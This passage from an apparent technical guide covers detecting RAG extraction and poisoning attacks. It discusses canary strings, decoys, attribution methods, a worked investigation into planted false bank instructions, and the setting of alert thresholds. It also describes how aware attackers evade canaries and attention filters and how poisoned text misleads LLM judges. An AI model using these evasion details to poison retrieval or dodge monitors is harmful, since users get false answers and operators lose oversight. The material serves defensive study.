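Operators can also detect extraction attempts by planting markers in the retrieved text that a normal answer should never contain. CanaryRAG, described by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, inserts meaningless strings into the retrieved chunks just before they enter the prompt. If one of these strings appears in an answer, the model is probably copying out its source text, and CanaryRAG stops the answer before the string reaches the user.

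An attacker who knows about the markers may try to keep them out of the answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs the query a second time in parallel, with an added instruction to print the markers. If too few appear, something in the user's query has probably interfered, and CanaryRAG also raises an alert. The second run raised detection of ordinary attacks only from 98.2% to 99.2%. Against two kinds of attacker who knew about the markers, it raised detection from 51.8% to 94.1% and from 23.4% to 95.6%.

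Xie and colleagues also measured how much of a 500-chunk store two attacks could recover in up to 1,500 attempts. Without a defence, the attacks recovered 50–97% of the chunks, depending on the system and the attack. With CanaryRAG, they recovered 0.2–8.8%, even though the test let the attacker continue after each alert. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. Running every query twice took about 1.9 times as much computation, but users waited no longer because the two runs happen at the same time.

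The false-positive rate was 0.08–0.15%, much lower than AdvGuard's. In a system with 100,000 queries a month, that would mean 80–150 false alarms. A user's chance of causing a false alarm also grows with the number of queries they make. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.15% gives someone who asks 50 questions a 7% chance of at least one. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes a trap for people who copy language models, raises this concern about its own detector, so it simulated 500 harmless sessions of 50 queries each. It also tested heavy users, such as a researcher who asks long technical questions. The researcher's queries scored as somewhat more suspicious than typical ones but didn't trigger the trap.

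CanaryRAG detects copied text, so it doesn't cover every extraction attack. Xie and colleagues exclude membership inference and questions about individual facts, and they didn't test attacks like IKEA, which use ordinary questions to collect information in paraphrased answers. Users who legitimately ask for an exact quotation may also cause more false alarms than the tests suggest. Because the alert depends on the answer, the operator has to add the alert to the retrieval log as a separate field, along with the chunks that contained the markers.

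### Decoy documents

A decoy is a false document that nobody needs for their work, so any access to it is suspicious. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on dishonest employees, describes earlier decoys such as fake emails in mailboxes and documents with false passwords that send an alert when someone opens them.

Decoys are harder to use in RAG because the search engine selects which documents to return. Someone who opens a file called "Executive passwords" chose to open it, but a basic vector search returns the k nearest chunks even when none is a good match. A decoy about passwords would probably appear whenever an employee asked about a forgotten password. The decoy should describe something unrelated to any real question, such as a project that doesn't exist. Before relying on it, the operator can replay old queries and count how often it appears. If it appears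 for none of 100,000 representative queries, its true rate is probably below 0.003%. The application should also log each hit and remove decoys from the results before they reach the model, so that no user receives false information.

Using several decoys makes it more likely that an attacker will retrieve one. If 20 of the 10,000 chunks in the earlier example are decoys, an account that has retrieved 952 chunks at random has an 86% chance of having hit at least one. The true chance is probably lower, because real attackers don't retrieve chunks at random, and a decoy far from every real subject may also be far from an attacker's queries. There seems to be no published test of decoys in a RAG store that measures the difference.

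## Tracing an answer back to the documents behind it

After an alert about a document or an account, a reviewer still has to find out whether anyone received a false answer. This requires attribution, which means establishing which retrieved chunks an answer cites or depends on. Logs often fail to distinguish four states of a chunk: retrieved by the search, placed in the prompt, cited in the answer, and decisive, meaning that the answer would change in substance without it.

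### Retrieved, in the prompt, cited, decisive

In this invented example, staff ask 100 questions about parental leave in a month. The table counts the questions for which each source reached each state:

| Source | Retrieved | In the prompt | Cited | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | 100 | 95 | 90 | 35 |
| Benefits guide 2024 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company glossary | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
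| Team newsletter | 55 | 55 | 4 | 50 |

A monitor that measures only retrieval would rank the benefits guide second, even though the reranker always drops it before it can affect an answer. It would rank the newsletter last, even though the model repeats the newsletter's incorrect number of weeks in 50 answers. Those answers usually link to the handbook, so counting citations would credit the handbook with almost every answer and the newsletter with almost none.

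Asking the model which documents it used is not a reliable way to trace an answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this method on false answers caused by planted texts. The model's explanations omitted 17–33% of the texts planted with PoisonedRAG, an attack that puts the same false answer in several documents, but less than 2% of planted texts that contained direct instructions. Some of the omitted texts may not have affected the answer, since the others supported it too, but a reviewer who relied on the explanations would have left them in the document store.

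### Removing a chunk and asking again

The direct test of influence is to remove one chunk, ask the model the same question and compare the answers. This is a leave-one-out test. If the model can report the probability of a given text, the reviewer can measure the effect without generating a new answer:

influence(i) = ln P(a | q, all chunks) − ln P(a | q, all chunks except i)

Here q is the question and a is the original answer. If removing a chunk lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.02, the chunk's influence is ln(0.80 / 0.02), or 3.7. A value near zero means the chunk made little or no difference. If the model returns only text, without probabilities, the reviewer has to generate a new answer for each removal, preferably several, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

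The test needs one extra model call per chunk. With 20 chunks per question, testing 100,000 questions a month takes two million calls, while testing 50 complaints takes only 1,000, or 5,000 if each call is run five times. *AttriBoT* (2024) estimates that a model with P parameters needs about 2PT arithmetic operations to read T tokens, so 20 removals take nearly 20 times as much computation as reading the original prompt. The paper says the full test takes too much computation to be practical for large models, and develops faster approximations. It also notes that usually only a few sources have much influence on an answer, so most removals change little.

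Leave-one-out tests fail when several chunks contain the same claim. If three planted chunks all give a false bank procedure, removing any one of them leaves two, so the answer stays the same and all three appear to have no influence. Testing every combination of 20 chunks would take more than a million calls, but removing a few well-chosen groups is usually enough, such as all chunks from one document, all chunks from one uploader, and all near-duplicates.

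This weakness may partly explain why AttriBoT, one of the approximations, did poorly in tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025). In *Who Taught the Lie?*, the researchers used it to look for poisoned texts after nine kinds of attack. It missed 33–52% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 30–47% of the harmless ones. The researchers attribute these errors to the method's reliance on a single measure, but the attackers had also planted five texts for each question, all aimed at the same answer.

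### Measuring attention instead

A cheaper approach uses numbers that the model already calculates. For each token it generates, a language model assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights control how much information it takes from each one. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, add up these weights for each retrieved passage. They first average the weights over all the model's layers and attention heads (the parallel units that calculate them). Then A[i, j] is the attention from answer token i to prompt token j, and

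Score(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j]

NPAS(z) = 100 × Score(z) / (sum of the scores of all retrieved passages)

The sum over j covers either all the tokens of passage z or only its 5 or 10 most attended tokens. Using only the most attended tokens stops a passage from scoring highly just because it is long. The Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS) is the passage's percentage of the attention given to all the passages.

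With ten harmless passages, each should get roughly 10%. A poisoned passage that determines the answer tends to get much more, especially on the words that contain the false answer. The Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) looks for this imbalance:

1. Calculate the NPAS of every passage and sort the passages by it, because models give slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the sorted passages and calculate the variance of the new scores.
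3. If the variance is above a threshold, remove the passage with the highest score and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when the variance falls to the threshold, or when the filter has removed the largest share of passages that the operator thinks an attacker could have planted.

If one passage gets 28% of the attention and the other nine get 8% each, the variance is (18² + 9 × 2²) / 10 = 36. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at 26.2, the mean plus one standard deviation for a set of clean searches. A single passage crosses this threshold at about 25% of the attention when the other nine share the rest equally.

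The main tests used ten passages, one of them poisoned. The variance distinguished a poisoned result list from a clean one for the same question 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When an attack had worked on the undefended system, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of cases on average, but in only 47% for the worst combination of model, attack and questions. For models whose attention weights aren't public, such as GPT-4o, the researchers calculated the scores with a small open model.

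On clean searches, the filter removed at least one harmless passage 24% of the time, with a range of 9–36% across two models and three question sets. These removals lowered accuracy on clean questions by only 4–6 percentage points. But the filter would be useless as an alarm by itself, because 100,000 ordinary questions would produce about 24,000 alerts. Attackers who design their text to get past the filter can succeed more often, in up to 35% of tests, though this takes a lot of computation.

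*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo et al., 2026) calls the same imbalance "attention collapse". Its detector, D-SCAN, divides the attention on each document by the document's length, converts the results into shares, and calculates the entropy of those shares. If five documents each have a 20% share, the entropy is 1.61. If one has 60% and the others have 10% each, it falls to 1.23. A simple classifier then combines this value with other attention statistics for documents and individual tokens.

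Ren and colleagues replaced two of five retrieved documents with poisoned ones and sampled ten answers to each question. D-SCAN's AUC was 0.83 to 0.93 on three sets of questions that require information from several documents, and 0.80 to 0.88 when they sampled only one answer. They don't report a false-positive rate. Half of the test cases were poisoned and F1 was 0.78 to 0.86, so if D-SCAN missed poisoned cases as often as it wrongly flagged clean ones, it flagged about 14–22% of clean cases. Its training and test documents both came from PoisonedRAG, so it may do worse against other attacks.

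Choudhary and colleagues found that the model was more confident in poisoned answers than in clean ones, so looking for hesitant answers would not reveal them. They also found that D-SCAN detected poisoned documents even when the attack failed and the model gave a different answer. This is useful for finding planted text early, but it means that a document can receive attention without determining the answer. They don't treat attention as a measure of cause either. A reviewer can use it to choose which chunks to remove first, then use the removal test to check whether those chunks affected the answer.

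### Why one correct document can look poisoned

Suppose the company changes its visitor policy and only one document in the store describes the new rules. When someone asks about them, the search returns this document along with nine about parking, badges and the old reception desk. The model takes its answer from the only relevant document, so that document gets most of the attention, and removing it changes the answer completely. A planted document with false rules could show the same high attention and the same change in the answer when removed.

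The AV Filter could therefore remove the only correct document. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this, and their method assumes that at least two harmless passages support the correct answer and that most of the retrieved passages are harmless. These assumptions are reasonable for well-known facts on the web, where most of their test passages came from, but much weaker for a company's own documents, where a rule often appears in only one place. D-SCAN probably has the same problem, because a question that needs only one document should concentrate attention on it even without an attack. D-SCAN was tested on questions that needed several documents.

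Comparing a document with its own past reduces these false alarms, as it does with slot shares. A document that became decisive yesterday and changed an answer that had been stable for months should be checked more closely than one that has been decisive for the same questions since March.

### TRACE and answers that several documents repeat

TRACE, a detector described by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for the opposite pattern, in which several documents push the model towards the same words. It measures influence with gradients, which show how much a tiny change in a token's embedding xᵢ would affect the probability of some target text y:

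influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

The gradient is taken with respect to xᵢ, and the bars denote its length. TRACE uses this measure in two phases:

1. The target text is "Yes, the answer is:". For each retrieved document, TRACE finds the five tokens with the most influence on it, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that appear in enough of the documents.
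2. Each remaining phrase becomes the target text in turn. TRACE finds the three most influential tokens in each document and checks whether they belong to the phrase. If the same token passes this check in enough documents, TRACE raises an alert.

For example, if four of five documents about supplier payments contain the phrase "email confirmation" and it is among the most influential phrases in one of them, the phrase passes the first phase. If "email" is then one of the top three tokens for producing that phrase in at least three documents, TRACE flags the search. The reviewer also sees the suspicious phrase. Under settings that favoured recall, the phrase matched the attacker's intended answer in about 90% of cases on two question sets and over 70% on the third.

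The results depend heavily on the settings. Recall exceeded 90% for nearly all six language models when a phrase had to appear in three documents in the first phase and a token in two in the second. The false-positive rate fell below 10% only when both phases required four. The table shows an intermediate setting, which requires four documents and then three, averaged over three models:

| Documents retrieved | Poisoned documents among them | Recall | False-positive rate on clean searches |
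|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 5 | 88% | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 58% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 85% |
| 5 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 13% |

With one poisoned document among five, TRACE raised an alert slightly less often than for clean searches, so its alerts did not help detect poisoning in that case. False alarms rise with longer result lists because harmless words have more chances to repeat. An operator who retrieves 20 documents would have to choose new thresholds.

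TRACE also raises false alarms when legitimate documents agree. At the intermediate setting, about 40% of its false alarms pointed to the correct answer. When Chen and colleagues tested 17 clean result lists in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate rose to 39%. An official procedure that several departments have copied into their own guides would look much like a coordinated attack. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screening step, partly because false alarms will outnumber real detections when attacks are rare.

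TRACE needs several poisoned documents to work, while the AV Filter needs most documents to be harmless, so each covers cases where the other is weak. Running both would also combine their false alarms, flagging about a third of ordinary searches if the alarms were independent and occurred at the rates above. It is more realistic to run them on searches that already look suspicious, for example because a new document has suddenly begun to dominate results on a sensitive topic.

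### Tracing back from a complaint

A complaint makes the search much easier because it gives the reviewer the question and the wrong answer. RAGForensics, the system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts with both. It retrieves the top k texts for the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. It sets aside the texts labeled as poisoned and searches again, so lower-ranked texts move up. It stops once it has found k texts that the model labels as harmless. With five results per search and five poisoned texts at the top, this takes about ten model calls.

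Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on 50 false answers for each of three attacks and three question collections. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 0.4–2.7% of the harmless ones. These error rates are much lower than those of the attention methods, but the task was easier because every complaint in the test came from a real attack, so the only harmless texts were those retrieved alongside poisoned ones.

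The same group's later system, RAGOrigin, addresses two weaknesses. The first is that text in a poisoned document can mislead the model that judges it. In tests of four attacks meant to make a RAG system refuse to answer, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the poisoned texts on two question collections. RAGOrigin doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It calculates three scores for each text:

- the similarity of the text's embedding to the question
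- the average log probability of the question's words when a language model has read the text
- the average log probability of the reported answer when the model has read the text and the question

RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and sorts the texts into two clusters. It treats the cluster with the higher average as poisoned. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most 1% of poisoned ones, even for the four attacks that defeated RAGForensics. Tracing each complaint took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

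The second weakness is that attackers may have planted more texts than fit into one result list, and the extra texts would replace the ones the reviewer removes. RAGOrigin therefore divides the ranked texts into groups of k and asks the question again with each group alone. It stops once half of the groups tested so far no longer produce the reported answer. For example, if the first two groups of five reproduce the false answer and the next two don't, it examines all 20 texts. When the researchers limited it to the top five, it missed 35–80% of the poisoned texts in six of nine attacks. This is probably because its clustering always splits the texts in two, so it labels some of them harmless even when all five are poisoned.

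For the same reason, RAGOrigin always flags some text, even if nobody has planted any, so the reviewer should first check whether the model gives the same wrong answer without any documents. This test correctly identified 97% of errors that didn't involve an attack. RAGForensics instead removes the suspicious texts and asks the question again. If the wrong answer remains, those texts didn't cause it.

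Neither check can distinguish a planted document from a genuine one that is out of date. Last year's price list, for instance, would cause a wrong answer that disappears once someone removes the list. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could also report a correct answer as wrong so that the system removes the genuine documents behind it. They recommend that a person verify the result, which seems essential before anyone deletes an official procedure.

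### An investigation from complaint to replay

In this invented case, an accounts clerk at the company with the false bank instructions reports on 1 December that the assistant told her a supplier can change its bank details by email. The official procedure requires a phone call to a known number.

**The answer and its chunks.** The reviewer finds the clerk's question in the retrieval log. Five chunks reached the prompt:

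| Rank | Chunk | Uploader | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier guide A | u-3316 | No |
| 2 | Supplier guide B | u-3316 | No |
| 3 | Payment procedure, chunk 8 | Finance team | Yes |
| 4 | Supplier guide C | u-3316 | No |
| 5 | Payment procedure, chunk 9 | Finance team | No |

The answer cites only the official procedure. Removing any one chunk doesn't change the answer. Removing both procedure chunks leaves it false, but removing all three supplier guides makes the model recommend a phone call again. It also recommends one with no documents at all, so the error didn't come from its training. Running each of these eight tests three times takes 24 model calls. The reviewer immediately hides the three guides from the search, since the next person to ask might send money to a criminal.

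The change log shows that account u-3316 added the three guides within four minutes on 4 November. The account belongs to a facilities employee who had never uploaded anything about finance. This doesn't prove that the employee wrote them, because someone may have stolen the account, or the employee may have shared a supplier's leaflet in good faith. The reviewer asks the security team to check the account's logins before contacting its owner through a different channel.

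The account has uploaded nine other files. Eight are building notices, and the ninth directs payroll forms to a new address that the payroll team doesn't recognise. A search for near-copies of the supplier guides finds a fourth version from a second account, u-4102. There are now five suspicious files from two accounts.

To find other affected answers, the reviewer searches the retrieval log for every chunk of the five files. The chunks were in the prompts for 26 answers, including the clerk's, which went to 19 people in total. The reviewer reruns the 26 questions with and without the files, and 17 answers change in substance. The people who received those 17 answers need a correction first, and the finance team checks every change of bank details since 4 November. The other nine answers are less urgent, but the reviewer keeps them on the list because a user could have opened a suspicious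 file from a link.

The reviewer quarantines the five files by moving them out of the index, and keeps copies along with their fingerprints and the relevant log entries. Deleting the files would destroy evidence and make an honest mistake harder to reverse. Someone reads the eight building notices and leaves them in the store. The operator also clears any cached answers and search results, because ConfusedPilot found that a planted document's effect could outlast its deletion.

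The reviewer replays the 26 questions against the cleaned index, along with several rewordings of each. Two answers about bank details are still false. A sixth file, worded differently from the others, had always ranked just below the top five, so it had never appeared in the log. It moved into the results once the supplier guides were gone. The reviewer quarantines this file too, checks its uploader, and repeats the test until none of the questions produces the false instructions.

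## False alarms and the choice of thresholds

The investigation of the false bank instructions began with a genuine complaint. A detector's alert is usually a worse starting point because it may well be false. The probability that an alert is real depends on the detector's recall r, its false-positive rate f, and the base rate b, which is the share of all items that are malicious.

### From error rates to precision

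Out of N items, bN are malicious, and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those by mistake. N cancels out of the formula for precision:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table shows the precision of a detector with 90% recall:

| Base rate | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
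| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |

Precision is a little under 50% when the false-positive rate equals the base rate. An operator who expects one malicious item in 10,000 therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01% for roughly half of the alerts to be real.

The same formula is often easier to use as odds:

odds that a flagged item is malicious = b / (1 − b) × r / f

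The likelihood ratio, r/f, is the rate at which the detector flags malicious items divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. At a ratio of 1, an alert carries no information about whether an item is malicious.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this argument to computer security. In its example, a small office's computers write a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate has to be 0.001% for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead reduces it to about 2%. False alarms therefore limit such a system much more than missed attacks do.

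The longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also considers how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on power station and factory operators suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

### How often Mirabel is wrong

Mirabel, the detector that flags queries matching one record unusually closely, shows how much a balanced test can hide. Choi and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of target queries (probes for records in the store) and non-target queries. For the S²MIA attack on NFCorpus, a medical collection, recall was 1.00 and precision 0.762. With a base rate of one half, the formula for precision becomes r / (r + f), which gives

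f = r × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.238 / 0.762 = 0.31

Mirabel flagged about 31% of the non-target queries, although Choi and colleagues had set its significance level to 5%. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 queries would produce 100 real alerts and about 31,200 false ones, so only 0.3% of the alerts would be real.

The 31% overstates the burden on honest users, because the non-target queries included probes for absent documents. The middle column below gives the rates implied by the precision figures from the comparison with honest queries alone, and the last column comes from the re-test in *Five Queries Are Enough*.

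| Collection | Honest queries flagged, Choi and colleagues | Honest queries flagged, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 25% | 59.6% |
| SCIDOCS | 26% | 88.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 0% | 51.8% |

The 0% comes from only 50 queries, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Even that is far below 51.8%, and the different embedding model may explain the gap.

In the re-test on TREC-COVID, Mirabel flagged 40.0% of the probes from IA, the attack that uses natural-looking questions, and 51.8% of honest queries. A flagged query was therefore less likely to be an IA probe than one picked at random (likelihood ratio 0.77). *Five Queries Are Enough* attributes the false alarms partly to users refining a question or asking follow-ups on the same topic, which produces the same similarity spikes as a probe.

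### What acting automatically costs

A false alarm that only adds a line to a list does little harm. Mirabel's automatic response, removing the best-matching document, does more. Choi and colleagues measured this on 200 honest questions from Natural Questions, with Wikipedia as the document store. The share of questions for which the top five results contained the answer (recall in the top five) fell from 0.222 to 0.172. The answer disappeared from the results for about ten of the 200 questions.

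The share of correct final answers fell less, from 0.272 to 0.253. Choi and colleagues explain that honest queries usually draw on several documents, so the others can make up for the missing one. But the model gave more correct answers than the search supplied, so some of them must have come from its training. That training doesn't cover a company's internal rules, and often only one document contains the rule. The loss in a company's system could be considerably larger, especially if Mirabel flags half of the honest queries.

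Defences against poisoned documents can also cause wrong answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one passage per question and ran the same 100 questions with and without each defence. They then read the 40 answers in which the false claim had appeared or disappeared when they turned on TrustRAG, a defence that filters documents and resolves conflicts between them. By their reading, TrustRAG had prevented 16 false answers and introduced six. An automatic search for the false claim had counted 20 of each, because it also matched answers that mentioned the claim in order to reject it. A report on a defence should therefore include both the answers it corrected and the ones it spoiled, and somebody should read a sample of them.

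### What one false-positive rate counts

A false-positive rate has no practical meaning until the operator knows what the detector tests and how often. Thornton's results for query pattern differential (QPD), the score that compares a document's appearances for sensitive and benign queries, show how easily this gets lost:

| Collection | Documents | False-positive rate | Recall | Reported "alerts/day" |
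|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange | 67,941 | 0.01% | 16.7% | 6.8 |
| FEVER | 96,561 | 0.01% | 66.7% | 9.7 |

Each reported number of alerts is the size of the collection multiplied by the false-positive rate (67,941 × 0.0001 is 6.8, and 96,561 × 0.0001 is 9.7). Thornton describes this rate of 0.01% as one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, but the figures count the false alarms from one scan of all the documents. They are daily figures only if the operator scans once a day, and they don't depend on how many queries people send.

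If the test contained six planted documents, which seems likely from the recall figures, QPD found one of them on the forum, with about seven false alarms, and four on FEVER, with about ten. Its precision would then be about 13% on the forum and 29% on FEVER.

The choice of unit can change the workload by a factor of 30. Take a company with 100,000 chunks, 5,000 accounts and 100,000 queries a month, each returning five results. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean:

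| What the detector tests | Tests per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Each query | 3,300 | 3 |
| Each account, once a day | 5,000 | 5 |
| Each retrieved result | 17,000 | 17 |
| Each chunk in the store, once a day | 100,000 | 100 |

At ten minutes per alert, the last row would keep two people busy full-time.

### An audit of a million clean passages

Habler and colleagues measured false alarms by running Cisco's hub detector on a million passages from MS MARCO, a collection taken from Bing search results, with no planted hubs. The combined score was below 2.3 for 99% of the passages and below 5.0 for 99.9%. None scored above 10, while the planted hubs in the smaller tests had scored 13 to 17.

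Whether this is a good result depends on the threshold. With an alert budget of 0.1%, reviewers always receive the 1,000 highest-scoring passages out of a million, and here all of them are harmless. The scanner's default labels mark everything above the 99th percentile as high risk, which would be 10,000 clean passages. A fixed threshold at a score of 10 would have raised no alerts.

However, Habler and colleagues tested the threshold of 10 on the million passages only for false alarms. The planted hubs' scores come from much smaller stores, and the hub score changes with the number of test queries per item. Nobody planted a hub among the million passages to check whether it would also score above 10.

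### Percentile, fixed and per-topic thresholds

A percentile threshold suits a team that can review a set number of alerts. It also adapts to a new embedding model, because it uses only the order of the scores. However, the number of alerts never changes. If the team gets 1,000 alerts in a quiet week, it also gets 1,000 in a week with an attack, so it can't detect the attack from the count, and it misses any planted items ranked below the top 1,000.

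A fixed threshold raises more alerts when something unusual happens, but one that suits one collection may not suit another. Kumar and Sahaym ran the first stage of TrustRAG with the same settings on four collections. It removed 1.4% of harmless documents from the medical results, about 15% from the general and legal results, and 66.5% from the financial results.

Setting the threshold on the operator's own clean documents is better, but the sample has to be large. Suppose the operator scores 200 clean documents and sets the threshold to flag the two highest-scoring ones, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. By chance alone, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 2.8%. With 20,000 clean documents, it would be between 0.9% and 1.1%. The new documents must also resemble the clean sample. DRS, for example, had a 1% target, but its false-positive rate varied from 3.5% to 15.4% across Kumar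 and Sahaym's collections.

Setting a separate threshold for each topic can reveal planted documents that a scan of the whole store misses because harmless hubs rank above them, but it multiplies the work. It also requires enough data in every topic, and 50 documents are too few for a reliable 1% threshold.

| Threshold | Alerts in a clean store | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | Always the same number | A team with fixed hours | A large attack overflows the budget |
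| Fixed score | Possibly none | Comparing one week with the next | The score means something else after an upgrade |
| Per topic | At least one per topic, if each has its own budget | A few subjects where errors are dangerous | Small topics give unstable thresholds |

A company might combine these types by using a fixed threshold for the whole store and a weekly budget of ten alerts for payments and five for medical advice. If the number of scores above the fixed threshold suddenly rose, the team would have a warning that its weekly budget was too small.

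### Testing the same things every day

False alarms accumulate when a monitor repeats its tests. If it checks 5,000 accounts every week with a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 50 a week.

Many of these false alarms will be repeats. The same auditor will probably exceed the limit every week, and the same glossary will appear at the top of every hub scan. A reviewer can approve the glossary once to suppress further alerts about it. The approval should apply to the fingerprint of the text, so that it expires when someone edits the page. It should also expire if the page starts to appear for much more varied queries. Approving an account or a whole folder indefinitely would let anyone who takes it over avoid these alerts.

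For the first scan of a large store, the operator can correct for the number of tests. The strictest method divides the acceptable risk among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 100,000 chunks, the false-positive rate for each chunk can be at most 0.00005%. Measuring a rate that low would take millions of clean examples.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alerts instead. It needs a p-value for each chunk, which is the chance that a harmless chunk would score at least as high. Suppose the ten most unusual chunks all have p-values of 0.005% or less. Among 100,000 harmless chunks, about five would score that high by chance. If the operator accepts that half of the alerts may be false, the procedure flags all ten for review. The operator still needs at least 20,000 clean scores, because a p-value as low as 0.005% can't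 be established from a smaller sample.

### Baselines that already contain the attack

A baseline that starts clean can become contaminated. Axelsson's 2000 article lists, among the problems of anomaly detection, that an attacker may teach the system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. For retrieval logs, this danger is greatest when the baseline updates itself. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when a source's share grows by more than 20% from one week to the next. A source that starts at 2% and grows by 10% a week never triggers the alert, but reaches 24% after half a year. Also comparing each week with a fixed reference period would reveal the growth within a few weeks.

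Planted passages can also contaminate the result list that a detector uses as its baseline. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that use retrieval scores, set to flag 1% of clean queries. With one planted passage among five results, detection stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages, it stopped none, perhaps because there were no normal results left for them to differ from.

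An operator can reduce the problem by keeping alerts out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. It also helps to compare new scores with the scores of a small stored set of documents that a responsible person has read and approved. Neither measure helps if the approved set is years out of date, so somebody has to maintain it.

### Requiring two signals

Waiting for two detectors to agree can remove most false alarms. Take a store of 100,000 chunks, 100 of them planted, and two detectors that each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

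| Rule | Planted chunks flagged | Harmless chunks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Both, with independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both, if they share half their false alarms | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Either one, with independent errors | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |

Most of the benefit of combining detectors disappears when they make the same mistakes. A high hub rate and a wide spread across topics are not independent signals, since a company's contacts page has both for the same reason. A high hub rate combined with an upload from an account that has never edited documents before is stronger evidence, because the two facts come from different logs and have different harmless causes.

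Requiring a second signal can make a detector worse. In the re-test on NFCorpus, a language model that read only the wording of queries flagged 91.0% of probes from MBA, an attack that copies long passages, and 3.3% of honest queries, a likelihood ratio of 28. Mirabel flagged 44.8% of the same probes and 59.6% of honest queries, a ratio of 0.75. If their errors were independent, requiring both to flag a query would lower the ratio to 21 and recall to 41%. Each signal should therefore show a likelihood ratio well above 1 on the operator's own data before it is added to a rule that requires several signals.

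A document aimed at one rare question may produce only one weak signal, so a rule that requires two signals to agree can miss it completely, even if the rule works well for hubs. A sensible compromise is to require two signals for automatic action and only one for review.

### Matching the response to the evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when intrusions are rare, most signals are false, so acting on every signal wastes effort, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. A retrieval monitor could similarly wait for more evidence before it restricts an account. However, several spikes from one user within ten minutes shouldn't count as separate evidence, since follow-up questions also cause them.

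Kumar and Sahaym give a way to calculate when to act. Let p be the probability that a document is malicious. Count the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless document as 1, the cost of letting a malicious one through as ρ, and the cost of a review as c. The expected costs are then:

- pass the document: ρp
- block it: 1 − p
- send it to a reviewer: c

Let p be the probability that a document is an attack, and let ρ be the loss from a missed attack divided by the loss from a wrongly blocked document. Without reviewers, blocking has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 1 / (1 + ρ). If ρ is 20, this threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Now suppose reviewers always decide correctly and each review adds a loss of 0.2 times that of a wrongly blocked document. With ρ still at 20, passing the document has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1%, review does between 1% and 80%, and blocking does above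 80%.

The same reasoning applies to Mirabel's alerts. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a flagged query had a 0.3% chance of being an attack, so given these harms the system should only log it. Hiding the document would be worthwhile only if a successful probe did more than about 310 times as much harm as withholding a document from an honest user. A probe might do that much harm if the document is a psychiatric record, but not if it is a travel policy.

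The calculation depends on an accurate p. Kumar and Sahaym's detector learned its probabilities from result lists in which 34% of the documents were poisoned, and they say this is the assumption that fails when the detector runs elsewhere. Their cost-based threshold changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test conditions. They explain that obvious traits in the planted documents push nearly all scores to the extremes, so any reasonable threshold gives the same result. They didn't test sending documents to a reviewer.

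For documents, the possible responses form a scale:

| Response | Suitable evidence | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | One weak signal, such as a hub rate slightly above normal | Almost none |
| Review | A strong signal, or a weak one on a sensitive subject | Minutes of a reviewer's time |
| Down-rank | Two independent signals, with a review still to come | Worse results for some questions |
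| Quarantine | A reviewer's confirmation, or very strong evidence where an error could be dangerous | A useful document disappears |

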